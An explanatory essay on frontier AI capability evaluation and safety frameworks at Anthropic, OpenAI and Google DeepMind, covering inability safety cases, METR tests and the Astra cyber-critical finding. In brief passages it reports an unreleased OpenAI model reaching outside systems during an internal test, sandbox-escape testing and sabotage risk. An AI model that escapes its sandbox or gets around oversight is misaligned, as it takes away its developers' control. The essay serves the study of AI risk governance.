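Failed attempts can't prove that a model lacks an ability, so it is hard for a developer to argue that a model is safe because it can't do something.

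Google DeepMind relies on an argument it calls an "inability" safety case, described in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). Researchers define the level of ability at which serious misuse could occur and link it to a score on a set of tests. If a model scores below that level, the company concludes that the model needs no special safeguards. Shah and colleagues warn that an attacker may put in much more effort than the testers, so a failed attempt at misuse inside the company is not enough evidence by itself.

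A test's design can also make low scores misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better on the Firefox benchmark after Anthropic removed the two most exploitable faults. A few of its runs suggest that it had recognised those faults as promising but couldn't exploit them, and that it explored others more thoroughly and successfully once they were gone.

High test scores can also leave it unclear whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic says that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that a model could help somebody make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are already available by the time a study this long finishes.

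In June 2026, METR gave Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR (2026) reported that it could not establish an upper limit with this set.

METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate" research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices in open-ended research. Its results were also consistent with the existing trend, and Anthropic provided a little more supporting evidence. The judgment is reasonable but depends heavily on the trend. If Mythos 5 had been much better than expected, the tests could not have shown by how much.

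METR's question was about dependability, which matters more for research than for an attack. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one threshold at the point where models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A model that could do a researcher's work only one time in 100 would be far below that threshold, but the same success rate at breaking into computers might be a serious problem.

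In external tests, Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, which no other frontier model had done. But the network had weak security and nobody defending it. The model failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control network, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. Its performance was still improving when it reached the token limit, so Anthropic treats these results as a minimum estimate of the model's ability.

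A developer that can't rule out an ability can act as though the model had it. By February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly hard to show that its models were below a threshold for automating AI research, and its assessments had become more subjective than it wanted. It judged that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold but published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for all its more capable models. This approach avoids relying entirely on an uncertain yes-or-no judgment, though a report is much less demanding than the strongest safeguards.

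### How the companies' frameworks differ

Anthropic's current policy has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems, and one for automated research. None covers cyberattacks. According to the system card, the policy did not require Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview, so the company's best-known response to a dangerous ability was a decision it made outside that policy.

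The policy also commits Anthropic to less than it used to. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, earlier versions required the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The version that took effect in February 2026 separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the company says it can't commit to carrying out those recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay development in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong case that its most capable models are safe.

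The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the High level until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The second rule matters because a developer's own staff, or the model itself, could cause harm before any customer has access.

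OpenAI had to apply the second rule in the summer of 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, reports preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. In a separate incident, an unreleased OpenAI model had reached outside systems during an internal test. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and the security of its research systems, and announced it would rewrite the framework.

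Two weeks later, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model had reached the Critical level, as the preliminary evidence had suggested. With suitable tools and access, it could find unknown faults in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate protections for research, use by staff and public release.

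Google DeepMind's approach uses forecasts most explicitly. Shah and colleagues say the company can prepare safeguards according to when it expects a model to reach a threshold. This saves effort if the forecast is good, but forecasts of individual abilities have a poor record. The approach also assumes that general ability will not jump sharply, and the Firefox results show that a particular ability can jump even when general ability does not.

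Governments have started to turn these voluntary practices into law. Anthropic says that laws in California and New York, and the codes of practice under the EU's AI Act, have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company assesses risks under the California and EU rules. It covers released models and, in some cases, models that only OpenAI's staff use, because those models might get around human oversight. Coverage before release matters because developers are most likely to see early signs of a dangerous ability then.

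### Do early signs cause too many false alarms?

A developer that acts on early signs will sometimes act on one that doesn't lead to a dangerous ability. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help as a reason for stronger safeguards. A year later, the company decided that the level of ability it had first chosen didn't justify them. It replaced the threshold with a checkpoint, which triggers more testing and faster preparation but doesn't automatically require new safeguards.

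Mythos Preview caused some smaller false alarms in its first weeks, when staff made several claims that it had produced a major research result by itself. Anthropic investigated and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified.

Precautions can have drawbacks for both developers and users. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The company also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, defenders outside the chosen group could not use it.

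A precaution can be worth its cost even if most alarms are false. If it costs $20 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage when the danger is real, it pays on average as long as more than 2% of alarms are real. These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones well. The calculation also leaves out the risk that staff who have seen many false alarms will ignore a real one.

Weak evidence also makes it harder to persuade others. Anthropic introduced its biological safeguards without being sure its models needed them, and found that this uncertainty left it with only a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

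These are good reasons to avoid a drastic response to a weak sign, but they don't justify doing nothing. If a single ambiguous result can stop a company's main project, its staff will be under pressure to find the result harmless. Halting all work on new models after two crude exploits would have been hard to justify, but warning software developers and fixing faults were far less disruptive. The faults were real, so Mozilla's repairs would have been worthwhile even if no later model had learned to exploit them.

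OpenAI responded to Astra in steps as the evidence grew. It tightened its security on preliminary evidence, ran more tests, and only then declared that the model had reached the Critical level. A developer can plan such steps in advance. For example, it might respond to a first confirmed success by running more attempts and privately warning the people at risk, to repeated successes by restricting access, and to dependable success by delaying the release. The plan has to allow for skipping steps, because the next model may regularly succeed at something the current one rarely manages.

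Nobody knows how often early signs of danger turn out to be false. Companies have more reason to publicise a warning that came true than one that didn't. If developers kept a record of each early sign, what they did about it and what later models could do, outside reviewers could work out the false alarm rate.
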